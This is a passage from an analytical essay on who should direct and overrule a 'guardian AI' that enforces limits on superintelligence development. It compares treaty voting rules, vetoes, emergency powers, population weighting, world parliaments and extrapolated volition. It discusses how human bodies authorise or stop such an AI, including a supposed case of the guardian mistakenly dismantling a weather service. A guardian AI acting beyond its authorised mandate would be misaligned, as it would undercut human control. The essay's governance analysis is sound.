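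Once a run has started, a veto can instead keep it going. The technical body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities, but each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this lets one government keep a dangerous system in training. The American government, for example, could overturn an order to pause an American company's run.

Countries outside the council have no vote on these decisions. The council can invite some of them to join its debates, as Ghana and Tunisia once did on the IAEA Board. Its two members can also amend the agreement by consensus. Scher and colleagues comment that amendments require "substantial support from the parties", but the text requires only the council's agreement. A country that disliked an amendment could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking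 equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

### One emergency change, day by day

In both drafts, the Director-General can immediately change a FLOP threshold, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the council's approval to continue.

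Suppose researchers discover a training method that gives small models abilities that used to need ten times as much computing. The Director-General lowers the reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP. China supports the change and the United States opposes it, because thousands of American companies and universities would have to report their work. Ten of the council's fifteen members support the change.

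| Day | Majority draft | Consensus draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The new threshold takes effect | The new threshold takes effect |
| 1 | The council has not reached consensus after 24 hours, so it votes 10 to 5 in favour | The United States objects |
| 2 to 30 | The threshold stays in force | The threshold stays in force, unless the American veto has already ended it |
| 31 | The threshold continues because the council approved it | The old threshold returns because the United States has not approved the new one |

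Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring, could complete a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP in under four days at full speed. Under the consensus draft, a laboratory that wanted to use the new method secretly would only have to wait until the restriction lapsed on day 31. If the Director-General had lowered the 10^24 cap instead, the lapse would matter less, because the Chinese inspector could still refuse to approve each run.

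The consensus draft does not make clear whether a veto can end an emergency change during its first thirty days. Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but it also says that emergency changes remain in effect for thirty days. If the veto applies immediately, the emergency power works only when neither superpower objects. If the veto has to wait, the Director-General can impose a rule on both superpowers for a month. The majority draft also does not specify whether a council vote against an emergency change would end it early.

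Neither version of Article III prevents the Director-General from declaring the same emergency again on day 31. In the majority draft, ten members could dismiss a Director-General who kept doing this. In the consensus draft, the United States and China must both agree to a dismissal, so China could keep in office a Director-General who repeatedly renewed a rule the United States opposed. The founders could prevent repeated declarations by allowing only one emergency change on the same grounds.

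Provisional action by a guardian AI would combine the two default rules. At first the AI could act until the governing body stopped it, but after a deadline it would have to reverse the action unless the body had authorised it. This suits only actions that the AI can undo, such as cutting the power to a data centre. The deadline would have to be hours rather than thirty days, because a month-long shutdown might drive away a data centre's customers or leave a hospital without its computers.

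The drafts let officials use the emergency power to change the rules themselves, which for a guardian AI would mean changing its mandate. An official with that power could add a prohibition without a vote, and the AI would start enforcing it worldwide within minutes. It would be safer to let officials order the AI to act provisionally within its existing mandate and require a full vote to widen the mandate.

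### How often each council could act

Under the majority draft, a proposal would pass in half of all possible combinations of council votes. Under the consensus draft, it would pass in one of four, since two members can vote in four ways and both are in favour in only one. Each additional member would halve that share.

| Council | Votes needed | Power to act | How often one member's vote decides |
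|---|---|---|---|
| Majority draft, most decisions | 8 of 15 | 50% | 20.9% |
| Majority draft, appointing or dismissing the Director-General | 10 of 15 | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| Consensus draft, two members | 2 of 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Consensus draft, if it grew to three | 3 of 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Consensus draft, if it grew to five | 5 of 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% |

With five members, such as the permanent five, the consensus council would pass a proposal in only one of the 32 possible combinations of votes, or about 3.1%. That is close to the Security Council's 2.6%, although the Security Council also needs the votes of four of its ten elected members. The United States and China would therefore have a strong reason to keep the council small. Adding a member would change the governance structure, which presumably requires an amendment, so either country could veto any newcomer.

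These figures treat votes as independent, which is a poor assumption for two rivals. A council of two might never agree on a proposal that one member saw as a gain for the other, while a council of fifteen could still reach eight votes. But two governments might agree faster than fifteen if a danger threatened both equally.

The consensus draft gives the United States and China much more influence than the majority draft does. Each of the two decides the outcome in half of the possible voting combinations, compared with a fifth under the majority draft, and each can veto any decision. Countries that might have won an elected seat would have no vote.

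Forethought's 2026 draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI also has a written voting rule, and it would suit the United States better than either MIRI draft. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone under Forethought's draft, whereas it could pass nothing without China under the consensus draft. Proposals to limit computing by treaty are older than all three drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft moratorium on training above a fixed amount of computing and cited an earlier proposal for an international organisation to oversee such a moratorium.

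### The reasons for the vetoes

In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had called the treaty a work in progress and warned that it might change. The consensus draft gives several reasons for its design, but none mentions the majority draft.

The main reason is political. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", and that no agreement is viable unless both the United States and China join. They expect the permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. The great powers made much the same argument at San Francisco in 1945, and it is convincing in both cases. A treaty that let eight other countries order inspections of American laboratories would have very little chance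 in the US Senate.

They also argue that the agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve a change. This is a good reason for a small council, but not for giving each member a veto, which makes changes harder. Two governments can perhaps negotiate quickly enough that the vetoes don't matter, but a council of five or ten members would lose this advantage.

Finally, they say that requiring consensus makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does protect the limits from a majority that wants to raise them. But the veto also blocks attempts to lower them, and limits that are never lowered would become weaker as training methods improved. A rule that required both governments' consent to relax a limit but only one's to tighten it would be a better way to resist that pressure. A proposal to tighten would pass under three of the four possible combinations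 of votes, and a proposal to relax under one. The draft already uses such a rule for individual training runs, since either inspector can refuse approval. If it applied to the limits themselves, it would let one government shut down an industry in which the other was ahead, so the leading country would probably refuse it.

Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, which they mistakenly attribute to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Board has 35 members and settles most questions by simple majority, so the majority-vote draft resembles it much more closely than theirs does.

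### Force without a vote

In both drafts, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" without its council's authorisation. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a facility. The party must try sanctions or other measures first unless there is an emergency, and it must publicly explain its target and when it will stop. Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft forbids the other parties to retaliate against measured actions of this kind. The 1946 American memorandum had similarly considered treating preparations for atomic war as an armed attack.

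The councils would judge such an attack afterwards. In the majority draft, any party can complain that an attack was a misuse of the article, and a majority of the council can find a violation even if the attacker is a permanent member. In the consensus draft, the council reviews every attack. But if a finding against the attacker needs consensus, as the council's other decisions do, then the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

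Scher and colleagues regard the threat of force as central to the agreement, and that threat also limits how useful a veto is. China could refuse an inspection of one of its data centres, but the United States would still have its own intelligence agencies and whatever information the technical body had collected, which the body may not withhold from it. A refusal might convince Washington that China was hiding something there and make an attack more likely.

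This threat might be enough against a small country. Between two nuclear powers, it would risk the outcome McNaughton warned of in 1946, when he said that sanctions against a great power would mean absolute war. Scher and colleagues mention a less dangerous alternative, which their draft does not adopt. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either government could stop the other's AI projects by permanently shutting down its clusters, without a vote or a war.

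The consensus draft can give its two members vetoes because each keeps its own means of checking and stopping the other. If governments instead handed enforcement to a guardian AI that prevented them from attacking each other, the same vetoes would protect their holders far more.

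## Votes for persons through population weights, a world parliament and extrapolated volition

A guardian AI would restrict what people everywhere may do, so everyone alive has some claim to a say in directing it. International bodies rarely recognise that claim. Votes allocated by money favour the rich, and when states have equal votes, one Tuvaluan has as much voting weight as 154,000 Indians.

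Giving populous states more votes is an imperfect way to represent people equally, because governments cast the votes and may not want what their people want. Labour formed the British government in 2024 with 34% of the votes cast, but it also represents the other 66% at the United Nations. An autocratic government may not know what its people think. Population weights would give China's leaders many more votes, although the country's 1.4 billion people cannot vote them out.

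### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose considered how to divide votes in the UN General Assembly. He concluded that giving each state votes in proportion to its population, the obvious way to count people through states, would favour the citizens of large countries. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) sets out his reasoning.

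A citizen influences an international vote in two steps. The citizen's vote must decide what the country wants, and the country's votes must then decide the result. The first happens only if everyone else in the country splits evenly. Suppose that each of *K* other voters says yes or no as if tossing a coin. The chance of an even split is

K! / (2^K × (K/2)! × (K/2)!) ≈ √(2 / πK)

With 4 other voters, 6 of the 16 possible combinations of votes are even splits, or 37.5%. The chance of an even split is 8% with 100 other voters and 0.8% with 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in voters cuts each voter's chance of breaking a tie to about a tenth.

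In the second step, a country's chance of deciding the result is roughly proportional to its votes, if no country dominates. To offset the first step and give every citizen the same overall influence, a country's votes should be proportional to the square root of its population.

The table applies this to three countries, using the UN's population projections for 2025 and treating everybody as a voter. The last three columns give each country's share if all 193 UN members voted.

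| Country | Population | Chance that one person decides the national vote | Equal votes | Square-root votes | Votes by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 1 in 48,000 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| United States | 347 million | 1 in 23,400 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Tuvalu | 9,500 | 1 in 122 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Under the square-root rule, India has 392 times as many votes as Tuvalu, but an Indian is 392 times less likely than a Tuvaluan to decide the national vote, so the two citizens have equal influence.

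At world scale, the rule would give the 27 members of the European Union about 11% of the votes with under 6% of the people, while India would have 4.6% of the votes with 18% of the people. This is fair only if the 27 governments decide separately, and they often agree on a common position first. A country could also double its votes by splitting into four equal parts.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński proposed square-root votes for the EU's Council of Ministers, where member governments vote on laws. They found that with a threshold of 62%, each of the 25 members' voting power matched its share of the votes almost exactly. The Council's power to act would have been 16.6%, against 3.6% under the rules agreed at Nice in 2001. About 50 scientists backed the idea in an open letter to the EU's governments, and Poland took it to the 2007 summit under the slogan "The square root or death", as *Invariably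 Suboptimal* (2008) recounts. The other governments did not adopt it.

No set of weights always gives the majority of people what they want. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a union of one state with 36 million citizens and another with 4 million. If 19 million people in the large state support a law and everyone else in the union opposes it, the law passes under votes proportional to population, even though 21 million people oppose it. Under the square-root rule, the large state would have 6 votes and the small state 2, so the law would still pass. The argument for square-root weights is that they make such results as rare as possible, provided that people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way.

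### Real voters move together

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption that people vote independently against American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If the assumption held, individual differences would cancel out in a large electorate, and big countries would nearly always have close votes. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so its result should be about six times less variable, but it isn't.

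They plotted the winning margin in each American state against the number of voters for every presidential election from 1960 to 2000. Under the coin-toss model, the margin should shrink in inverse proportion to the number of voters raised to the power of 0.5, but the best-fitting power was 0.16. Elections to Congress and state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, showed a similarly weak effect of size. These figures suggest that the chance of one vote deciding an election falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of voters (roughly its 0.9 power), much faster than Penrose assumed.

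They attribute this to events such as a recession or a scandal, which move millions of people the same way. To check this, they shifted each year's national result to a tie and randomly reassigned congressional districts to states, which removed the shared swings. The best fit was then 0.494, almost exactly the value Penrose's rule requires.

Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are "basically fair". If votes scale with population to the power 0.9, India should have about 47,000 times as many votes as Tuvalu. That is a little under a third of the ratio of their populations (154,000) and about 120 times the ratio under Penrose's square-root rule (392). Applying the 0.9 power to these countries extrapolates far beyond the American and European elections in which the pattern was found.

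For countries with competitive elections, the evidence favours something close to votes by population. Supporters of square-root weights can answer that a constitution has to last, so it should not depend on how people vote now. That is a sensible reason to keep today's alliances out of the rules, but shared swings of opinion are a lasting feature of politics, and a frightening report from a guardian AI would probably move a whole country at once.

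Neither calculation works for a country without such elections. If ordinary people there have no chance of deciding what their government does, giving that government more votes increases its power but gives them no influence.

### The EU's double majority

The EU rejected square-root weights and chose two tests. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, which Lewik's *qualified majority for acting in the council of the european union* reproduces, a proposal needs the support of at least 55% of the Council's members, or 15 of 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The first test protects small states and the second protects large ones.

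Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's people, enough to defeat any proposal on the population test, but a blocking minority must also include at least four members. The Council of the European Union's *qualified majority* page explains that the population test no longer matters when fewer than four members vote against. Unlike on the IAEA Board, a government cannot help a proposal pass by abstaining, because abstentions count as votes against.

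The threshold rises to 72% of the members, or twenty, if the proposal does not come from the EU's executive, the Commission, or from its foreign policy chief. A governing body could likewise require fewer votes for an authorisation that its inspectors recommended than for one that a member state proposed against a rival.

If the 193 members of the UN used the same rule, a proposal would need 107 states with 65% of the population. India and China together have just over 35%, so without the four-member rule they could block any proposal. The United States alone would fall far short of a blocking share. Even the nine founders in MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project have only about 9% of the world's people, and they would need other states to block a proposal on either test. A government that led in AI would probably demand further protection, such as a veto or its own chamber.

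Combining a membership test with a population test can also shift power in ways that are hard to predict from either test alone. When the United Kingdom left the EU, each remaining country became a larger share of the membership and of the population, yet *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) calculates that the seven smallest countries lost voting power. Middle-sized countries can also lose when the population test helps the largest states and the head count helps the smallest. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found that an earlier draft of the double majority, with thresholds of 50% and 60%, would have raised Germany's share of the total voting power from 8.6% to 13.4% and Malta's from 1.0% to 1.6%, while cutting Poland's from 8.1% to 6.7%.

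Changing the thresholds affects countries differently too. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) finds that countries with about 4% of the EU's population, such as the Netherlands and Romania, have almost the same power whatever the two thresholds are. A middle-sized country negotiating over a governing body might therefore do better to bargain over something other than the thresholds.

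### Growing a population to gain votes

Any voting rule that counts people rewards governments for having more of them. That hardly matters while populations grow by a few per cent a year, but Forethought warns that after AGI a country could multiply its population with digital citizens or artificial wombs.

The rest of the world has about 7.8 billion people, so with one vote per person the United States would need slightly more than that for a majority. This is 23 times its present population, or between four and five doublings. Under Penrose's square-root rule it would need about 655 billion people, or nearly eleven doublings. If a government could double its digital population every month by buying computers and copying minds, the square-root rule would delay the takeover by about half a year.

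The double majority would be less affected, since new citizens would count only towards the population test. A government with most of the world's people would still need the support of 106 other states, and the four-member rule would stop it from blocking proposals on its own.

Forethought's solution is to fix each country's votes in advance. It admits that a country's votes might then start out in proportion to its population and later bear no relation to it. England had this problem before 1832, when the borough of Old Sarum sent two members to Parliament although almost nobody lived there.

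Population weights can go out of date even without AGI. The UN projects that China's population will fall from 1.42 billion to about 630 million by 2100, while Nigeria's doubles to nearly 480 million. If each country's votes stayed fixed in proportion to its 2025 population, a person in China would have about four and a half times the voting weight of a person in Nigeria by 2100. Fixed votes would also leave digital people with no influence unless their own country let them vote. If these people were conscious and came to outnumber everyone else, most of the people alive might have no say.

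Fixing national shares also does not remove the incentive to multiply, because a faction could outgrow its rivals inside a country and take control of that country's share.

A compromise would be to update the votes at each census but limit how fast any country's share could rise. A limit of 4% a year would allow almost any growth from ordinary births, and a country would need about 18 years to double its votes, which would give other governments time to respond. The compromise would also need an honest census and an agreed definition of a person, and both would become harder to get once they decided who controlled a guardian AI.

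### Seats in a world parliament

People could also choose representatives who do not answer to their governments. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, and Andrew Strauss, a law professor, proposed a global parliament in *Foreign Affairs* in 2001. They thought 20 or 30 countries from different regions and income levels could found it by treaty and let others join later. It would begin with mainly advisory powers and gain influence because, unlike any other world body, it would be elected directly by voters.

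In *A World Parliament* (2018), Jo Leinen, a German member of the European Parliament, and Andreas Bummel, who runs a campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly, propose starting such a parliament inside the United Nations. The General Assembly could create it as a subsidiary body under Article 22 of the UN Charter, and no permanent member could veto the decision. The first delegates could come from national parliaments. Direct elections would follow, and only an elected assembly would get the power to make law.

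The European Parliament developed along these lines. It began in 1952 with delegates from national parliaments, held its first direct elections in 1979 and later gained a share in lawmaking. The Pan-African Parliament opened in 2004 with five members from each country and has remained advisory, so the first step does not guarantee the later ones.

Leinen and Bummel favour degressive proportionality, in which larger countries have more seats but fewer per person. The European Parliament gives Germany 96 seats and Malta 6, so a German member represents about nine times as many people as a Maltese one. In a world assembly of 700, strict proportionality would give India 125 seats and the United States 30, but more than 100 states would be too small for a full seat. If seats were shared in proportion to the square root of population, with at least one for each state, India would have about 32,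 the United States 16 and Tuvalu one.

Countries without free elections pose the hardest problem for a world parliament. If national parliaments send delegates, China's would come from the National People's Congress, whose full session has never voted down a proposal. Supporters accept this during the advisory stage, hoping that open debate will loosen governments' control over their delegates. But an assembly that directed a guardian AI would have real power from its first day. Its founders could let unfree governments choose delegates, which gives those governments extra votes, or leave the seats empty, which punishes people for having no say at home. Elections could not be held without a government's cooperation unless the guardian AI protected the polling stations, which would go far beyond its mandate.

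Forethought doubts that representing all of humanity is worth the difficulty. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. A global electorate might therefore choose authoritarians. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while then including everyone else multiplies it by less than 100. Most of the beings whose interests matter are future people, animals or digital minds, and no electorate today includes them.

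That calculation makes sense if the aim is to represent many moral views, but it is a poor answer to someone who believes that each person has a claim to be heard, since the seven billion people outside the coalition would still have no vote. The survey is more troubling, although voters who like strong leaders at home may not want to live under another country's strong leader.

### Citizens' assemblies by lottery

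A lottery can reach people in unfree countries without an election. In 2021 researchers and civil society organisations held the Global Assembly on climate change. A computer picked 100 places around the world, favouring densely populated ones, and local organisations found candidates near each. A second lottery selected 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and views on climate change. About a third of them lived in India or China. They deliberated online for 68 hours, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The governments there had no duty to respond, and the declaration had little visible effect on what they agreed.

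Other organisers have used larger samples. In September 2009 the Danish Board of Technology, then a public advisory body, arranged for about 4,000 people in 38 countries to discuss climate policy on the same day. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford University to consult more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality, though Meta chose the question and kept the power to decide.

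An assembly's size matters more when its vote is binding. If 55% of humanity supports a proposal, an assembly of 100 people chosen at random has about one chance in seven of producing a majority against it. With 1,000 members, the chance is below one in a thousand. Real assemblies are less accurate than this because people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse.

An assembly of this kind could vote on a guardian AI's mandate, since that decision would allow months for discussion. It would be too slow for an urgent authorisation unless members served on call in shifts. A government could also pressure a citizen who voted to let the AI shut down one of that government's laboratories, so the organisers would need to hold a secret ballot and be able to protect it.

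### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2001 Sysop gave nobody a vote. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should start from the wishes of every living person, also without a vote. It would model each person's mind and predict what that person would want if they learned more, thought longer and became more like the person they wished to be, while others did the same. The AI would act on the predictions where they agreed.

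Yudkowsky illustrates extrapolated volition with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition (what he would choose if he knew the facts) is for box B. Yudkowsky's AI would follow people's volitions rather than the decisions they record on a ballot.

Under extrapolated volition, a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, so it differs from majority rule with better-informed voters. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to rule one out. This lower threshold for prohibitions would suit a guardian AI. But within two days of finishing the essay, he decided that these rules might not belong in the starting program, because a requirement to compromise could prevent people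 from replacing it with something better. He meant the procedure only as a first step, after which humanity's volition might choose a legislature, a different AI or no AI at all.

### Why everyone would count

Among Yudkowsky's several reasons for including everybody are that programmers are ordinary people who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and that they could be wrong. Most people in 1800 held moral views that now seem appalling, and a machine that enforced those views forever would have been a disaster. Extrapolating what people would come to believe lets the AI correct its makers' mistakes.

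Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. He imagined cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. They could not expect him to follow the Qur'an. The best advice he might accept would be to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world, and by the same reasoning the al-Qaeda programmers should do the same. Finally, Yudkowsky wanted humanity to remain in charge. As people became wiser, their decisions would match their volitions, and the system would gradually turn into direct voting.

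Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, adds a bargaining argument. If Alice wants the AI to follow her volition and Bob wants it to follow his, neither can give Carol a reason to prefer one of them, so all three may agree to include everyone. The entry proposes starting with people alive now, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead because neither can object, and because the living would protect animals or honour the dead if, on reflection, they wanted to. Because this electorate is fixed, nobody could gain influence by creating people after the AI had started.

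A reader's comment on the entry disputes that equal weights are the natural point of agreement. A rich person could argue for weights based on present influence, and someone else could argue for counting everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. The same would be true of governments such as the United States, which would have 52% of the votes under MacAskill's plan but has only about 4% of the world's people.

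### Disagreement and the problem of checking

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems with the proposal, the difficulty of building it and the possibility that human values do not converge. Yudkowsky admits the first. He also expects some disagreement to remain, and thinks the AI should leave people's options open where it does and shut down safely if humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict. Arbital compares such partial agreement to people who all want not to be killed but disagree about pizza toppings. A guardian AI could enforce the shared wish and ignore the toppings. But governments' real disputes, such as who may train large AI systems and who profits from them, look more like the disagreement over toppings, except that people would fight over them.

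Extrapolated volition could also converge on a frightening result. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people would care about others even after reflection. The remaining 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, and might vote to exclude the 20%. He thinks this is unlikely but does not rule it out. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting program because he expects he would get some of the rights wrong.

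A small minority could be dangerous if the default rule, which applies when talks fail, were badly chosen. In one of Bostrom's models, different moral views bargain like parties in a parliament, and each has a chance of becoming dictator if they fail to agree. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw in this default. Suppose that 1% of people truly want a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, drawing a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than no future. They would concede almost anything to the 1% to avoid it. A governing body would face the same risk if one member could make the outcome of a failed vote terrible for the others.

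It would be hard to tell whether the AI had got the answer right, whereas the losers of a ballot can at least demand a recount. Yudkowsky suggests a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future and could only accept or reject it. That might catch a disaster, but it would also give one person from the present a veto over the future. An Arbital article gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such a machine and reject its output because it contains no glorious deaths in battle.

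Arbital's own version has a second check. The AI would first work out what everyone wants, and then what the project's contributors would want, weighted by contribution. If the contributors would reject the result, the AI would try again, leaving out wishes that showed no concern for anyone else. After a second rejection the AI would shut down safely, and its makers would rethink or follow a previously agreed fallback plan. The contributors would therefore have a veto, with votes weighted much as in Intelsat.

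The Arbital entry says extrapolated volition is too hard for a first superintelligence, which should have a limited task instead. A guardian AI would be a first superintelligence with a limited task. Extrapolated volition is therefore more plausible as a replacement for the governing body when its term ends than as a way to direct the guardian AI. Even then, the members would have to decide whether to believe the AI's account of what humanity wants. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. He argues that a superintelligence could do better than a politician, but the people under its rule would need some way to tell whether it did.

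## One decision about a guardian AI under each voting rule

Suppose the guardian AI reports a hidden data centre where engineers are close to completing a superintelligence, and proposes to disable the computers there. The governing body must authorise or refuse the action. The result depends on the voting rule, the default rule and the country where the data centre is located.

### The authorisation

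The first case is a data centre in Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Nobody knows how governments would vote on it, but their 2022 votes on Ukraine are a usable stand-in because they show which governments were willing to oppose Russia publicly. Russia vetoed the Security Council's draft resolution. On the IAEA Board, 24 members voted against Russia over the Zaporizhzhia power station and 2 voted with it. In the General Assembly, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, 5 voted against and 35 abstained, including China and India. All nine founding states of MacAskill's proposed AGI project were among the 141.

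The table applies those votes to the Russian data centre, assuming that all the equity in the 52% plan carries votes and that only the governments that voted with Russia would support a stop order.

| Voting rule | Who can force action | Who can block it | Russian project if the guardian waits for authorisation | Russian project if the guardian acts until stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | All five permanent members plus four elected ones | Any permanent member, or seven elected ones | Survives | Disabled |
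| IAEA-style board of 35, simple majority | 18 members, or fewer if some abstain | 18 members, or fewer if some abstain | Disabled | Disabled |
| One state, one vote, two thirds of 193 | 129 states | 65 states | Disabled | Disabled |
| 52% plan | The United States and five other founders, with two thirds of the equity between all supporters | The United States, or any four founders | Disabled | Disabled |
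| Unanimity | All members together | Any member | Survives | Disabled |
| Double majority | 107 states with 65% of the world's people | 87 states, or four or more with over 35% of the people | Survives | Disabled |

If the guardian waits, the project survives under three rules. Russia's own vote saves it in the Security Council and under unanimity. Under the double majority, abstaining governments save it, because an abstention counts against the proposal and the 141 states contained fewer than half of the world's people.

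If the guardian acts until the body stops it, the voting rule makes no difference. Russia had four allies in the General Assembly, and five states cannot pass a stop order under any of the six rules. A deadlock therefore lets the guardian destroy the project, whereas the project would survive a deadlock if the guardian needed the body's approval to act.

Under the 52% plan, some of the other permanent members would do better than Russia and some would do worse. The United States could protect its own project alone. Britain, a founder, would need the support of three other founders. China and France would have no way to block the action.

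If the data centre were in a small state instead, that state's own vote would rarely matter, so its safety would depend on its allies. When the IAEA Board found in 2011 that Syria had secretly built a reactor, Russia and China voted against the finding and lost. In the Security Council, either of them could have blocked action against Syria. The Council's rule protects the allies of its five permanent members, while the 52% plan protects mainly the allies of one government. With equal votes, the small state would need 64 allies of any size. Under the double majority, India, China and any two other states could protect it.

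Unanimity protects a small state only if that state is a member. In the council that Scher and colleagues propose, a small state would need the United States or China to refuse on its behalf.

### The stop order

Suppose instead that the guardian AI is mistaken, and the computers it is dismantling run a weather service. The host state asks for a stop order. If the governing body uses the same voting rule for stop orders as for authorisations, any group that could have blocked the authorisation can now block the stop order and let the dismantling continue.

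Russia's veto would not help it overrule the guardian. In the Security Council, it would need eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members. A small state without a seat would need nine votes and no veto from any permanent member. If all states had equal votes, 129 would have to agree that the guardian was wrong, although 65 could have blocked the action beforehand.

The default rule matters much less under a simple majority, because 18 members of a 35-member board can either start an action or stop it.

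Under the 52% plan, the United States could stop the guardian alone if the decision needed only an ordinary majority. But Forethought's draft treaty lists enforcement among the major decisions. If halting an enforcement action counts as enforcement, the United States would need other members' votes to protect its own weather service.

### A vote that carries itself out

Existing international bodies rely on governments to carry out their decisions, so a great power that loses a vote can still refuse to comply. Russia kept its army in Ukraine after losing the General Assembly vote. A guardian AI would carry out the decision itself, so an outvoted government would lose its computers whether or not it accepted the result.

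With a guardian AI, no member would have to send soldiers. This removes one of the UN founders' reasons for the veto, which was that nobody could expect the permanent members to act on a decision they had opposed. US senator Tom Connally said that the United States would supply most of the resources and manpower and should keep the right to refuse. Even the veto's leading critic, the Australian delegate Herbert Evatt, did not mind a veto "in a shooting-match", because the big powers would do the shooting, but he objected to one in a "talking match" (quoted in James 2024, *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*).

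It also weakens the argument that outvoting a great power leads to war. But Russia might still retaliate against the governments that voted to shut down its data centre, and the guardian could prevent this only if it could also disable Russian missiles. A mandate that broad would alarm every nuclear power, but under a narrower one the argument still partly holds.

According to Forethought's overview of voting rules, another advantage of unanimity is that states tend to comply with decisions they have all agreed to. This advantage would have no value with a guardian AI. The case for strict rules would then depend on the protection they give losers and their effect on states' willingness to join.

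That protection would matter more than it does now, because losing a vote would have worse consequences. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study the closest technical equivalent of a vote that takes effect automatically. They describe AI chips with a built-in security processor that enforces an agreed set of rules and accepts a new set only when enough governments have signed it cryptographically. No government could change the rules alone or suddenly stop obeying them.

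They compare two ways of approving new rules. In the first, every state in a small group of major states must sign, so each has a veto. In the second, a set number of signatures is enough, such as ten out of fifteen, so a state could block a change alone only if it held six. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block, because nothing guarantees that the rules will stay neutral. A majority could slow down a type of chip that only one country uses, or pressure the leading country into sharing its technology. A majority of the members directing a guardian AI could do the same by widening its mandate. The drawback of giving each major state a veto is that the state least worried about a danger decides whether anyone acts on it.

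The founding of the UN supports Aarne and Petrie's expectation. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* reports that governments in 1945 expected the UN to have a serious force of its own, which presumably made a veto seem more important to the great powers. The committee of generals that was to direct the force was effectively defunct by 1948, but the veto remained.

Even a veto may not reassure a government if the system can act without a vote. Every member of the League of Nations' Council had a veto, yet the American Senate rejected the League. James explains that opponents feared Article X of its Covenant, which seemed to oblige members to defend each other's territory automatically, without a vote they could veto. A guardian AI that acts until the body stops it would raise the same objection, and the objection would be stronger because the AI could act on its own,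 whereas Article X turned out to be unenforceable.

### The founding problem

Great powers can demand a veto before the guardian AI exists, while they can still threaten to withhold chips or start a rival project. Forethought also lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres as threats that governments might make. Most of these threats stop working once the guardian is running, so a government that gives up its veto at the founding probably cannot bargain for it later.

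James thinks the number of vetoes in 1945 could easily have been different, but no lower than three, because there would have been no UN without the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Connally told the other delegates that the United States could simply make an alliance with the other two "and be done with it". Harry Truman, the American president, later wrote that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate". France had signalled before the conference that it would decline a permanent seat, but its leaders wanted a veto once they accepted that others would have one. According to a United Nations record, a delegate complained to the General Assembly in 1946 that the veto clause virtually disfranchised over 60% of the world's peoples, but by then his only alternative was to leave the UN.

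A rough calculation suggests that the government more likely to win an AI race would be more reluctant to join a governing body without a veto. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals that can keep an agreement or race to build powerful AI. They value the agreement at 1 and winning the race at about 1.5, and put the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at about 10%. If losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, a government with a 70% chance of winning values the race at 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.945. It will join without a veto only if it thinks the chance that a majority will ruin it is below about 5%. A rival with a 30% chance of winning values the race at 0.405 and would accept a chance of almost 60%.

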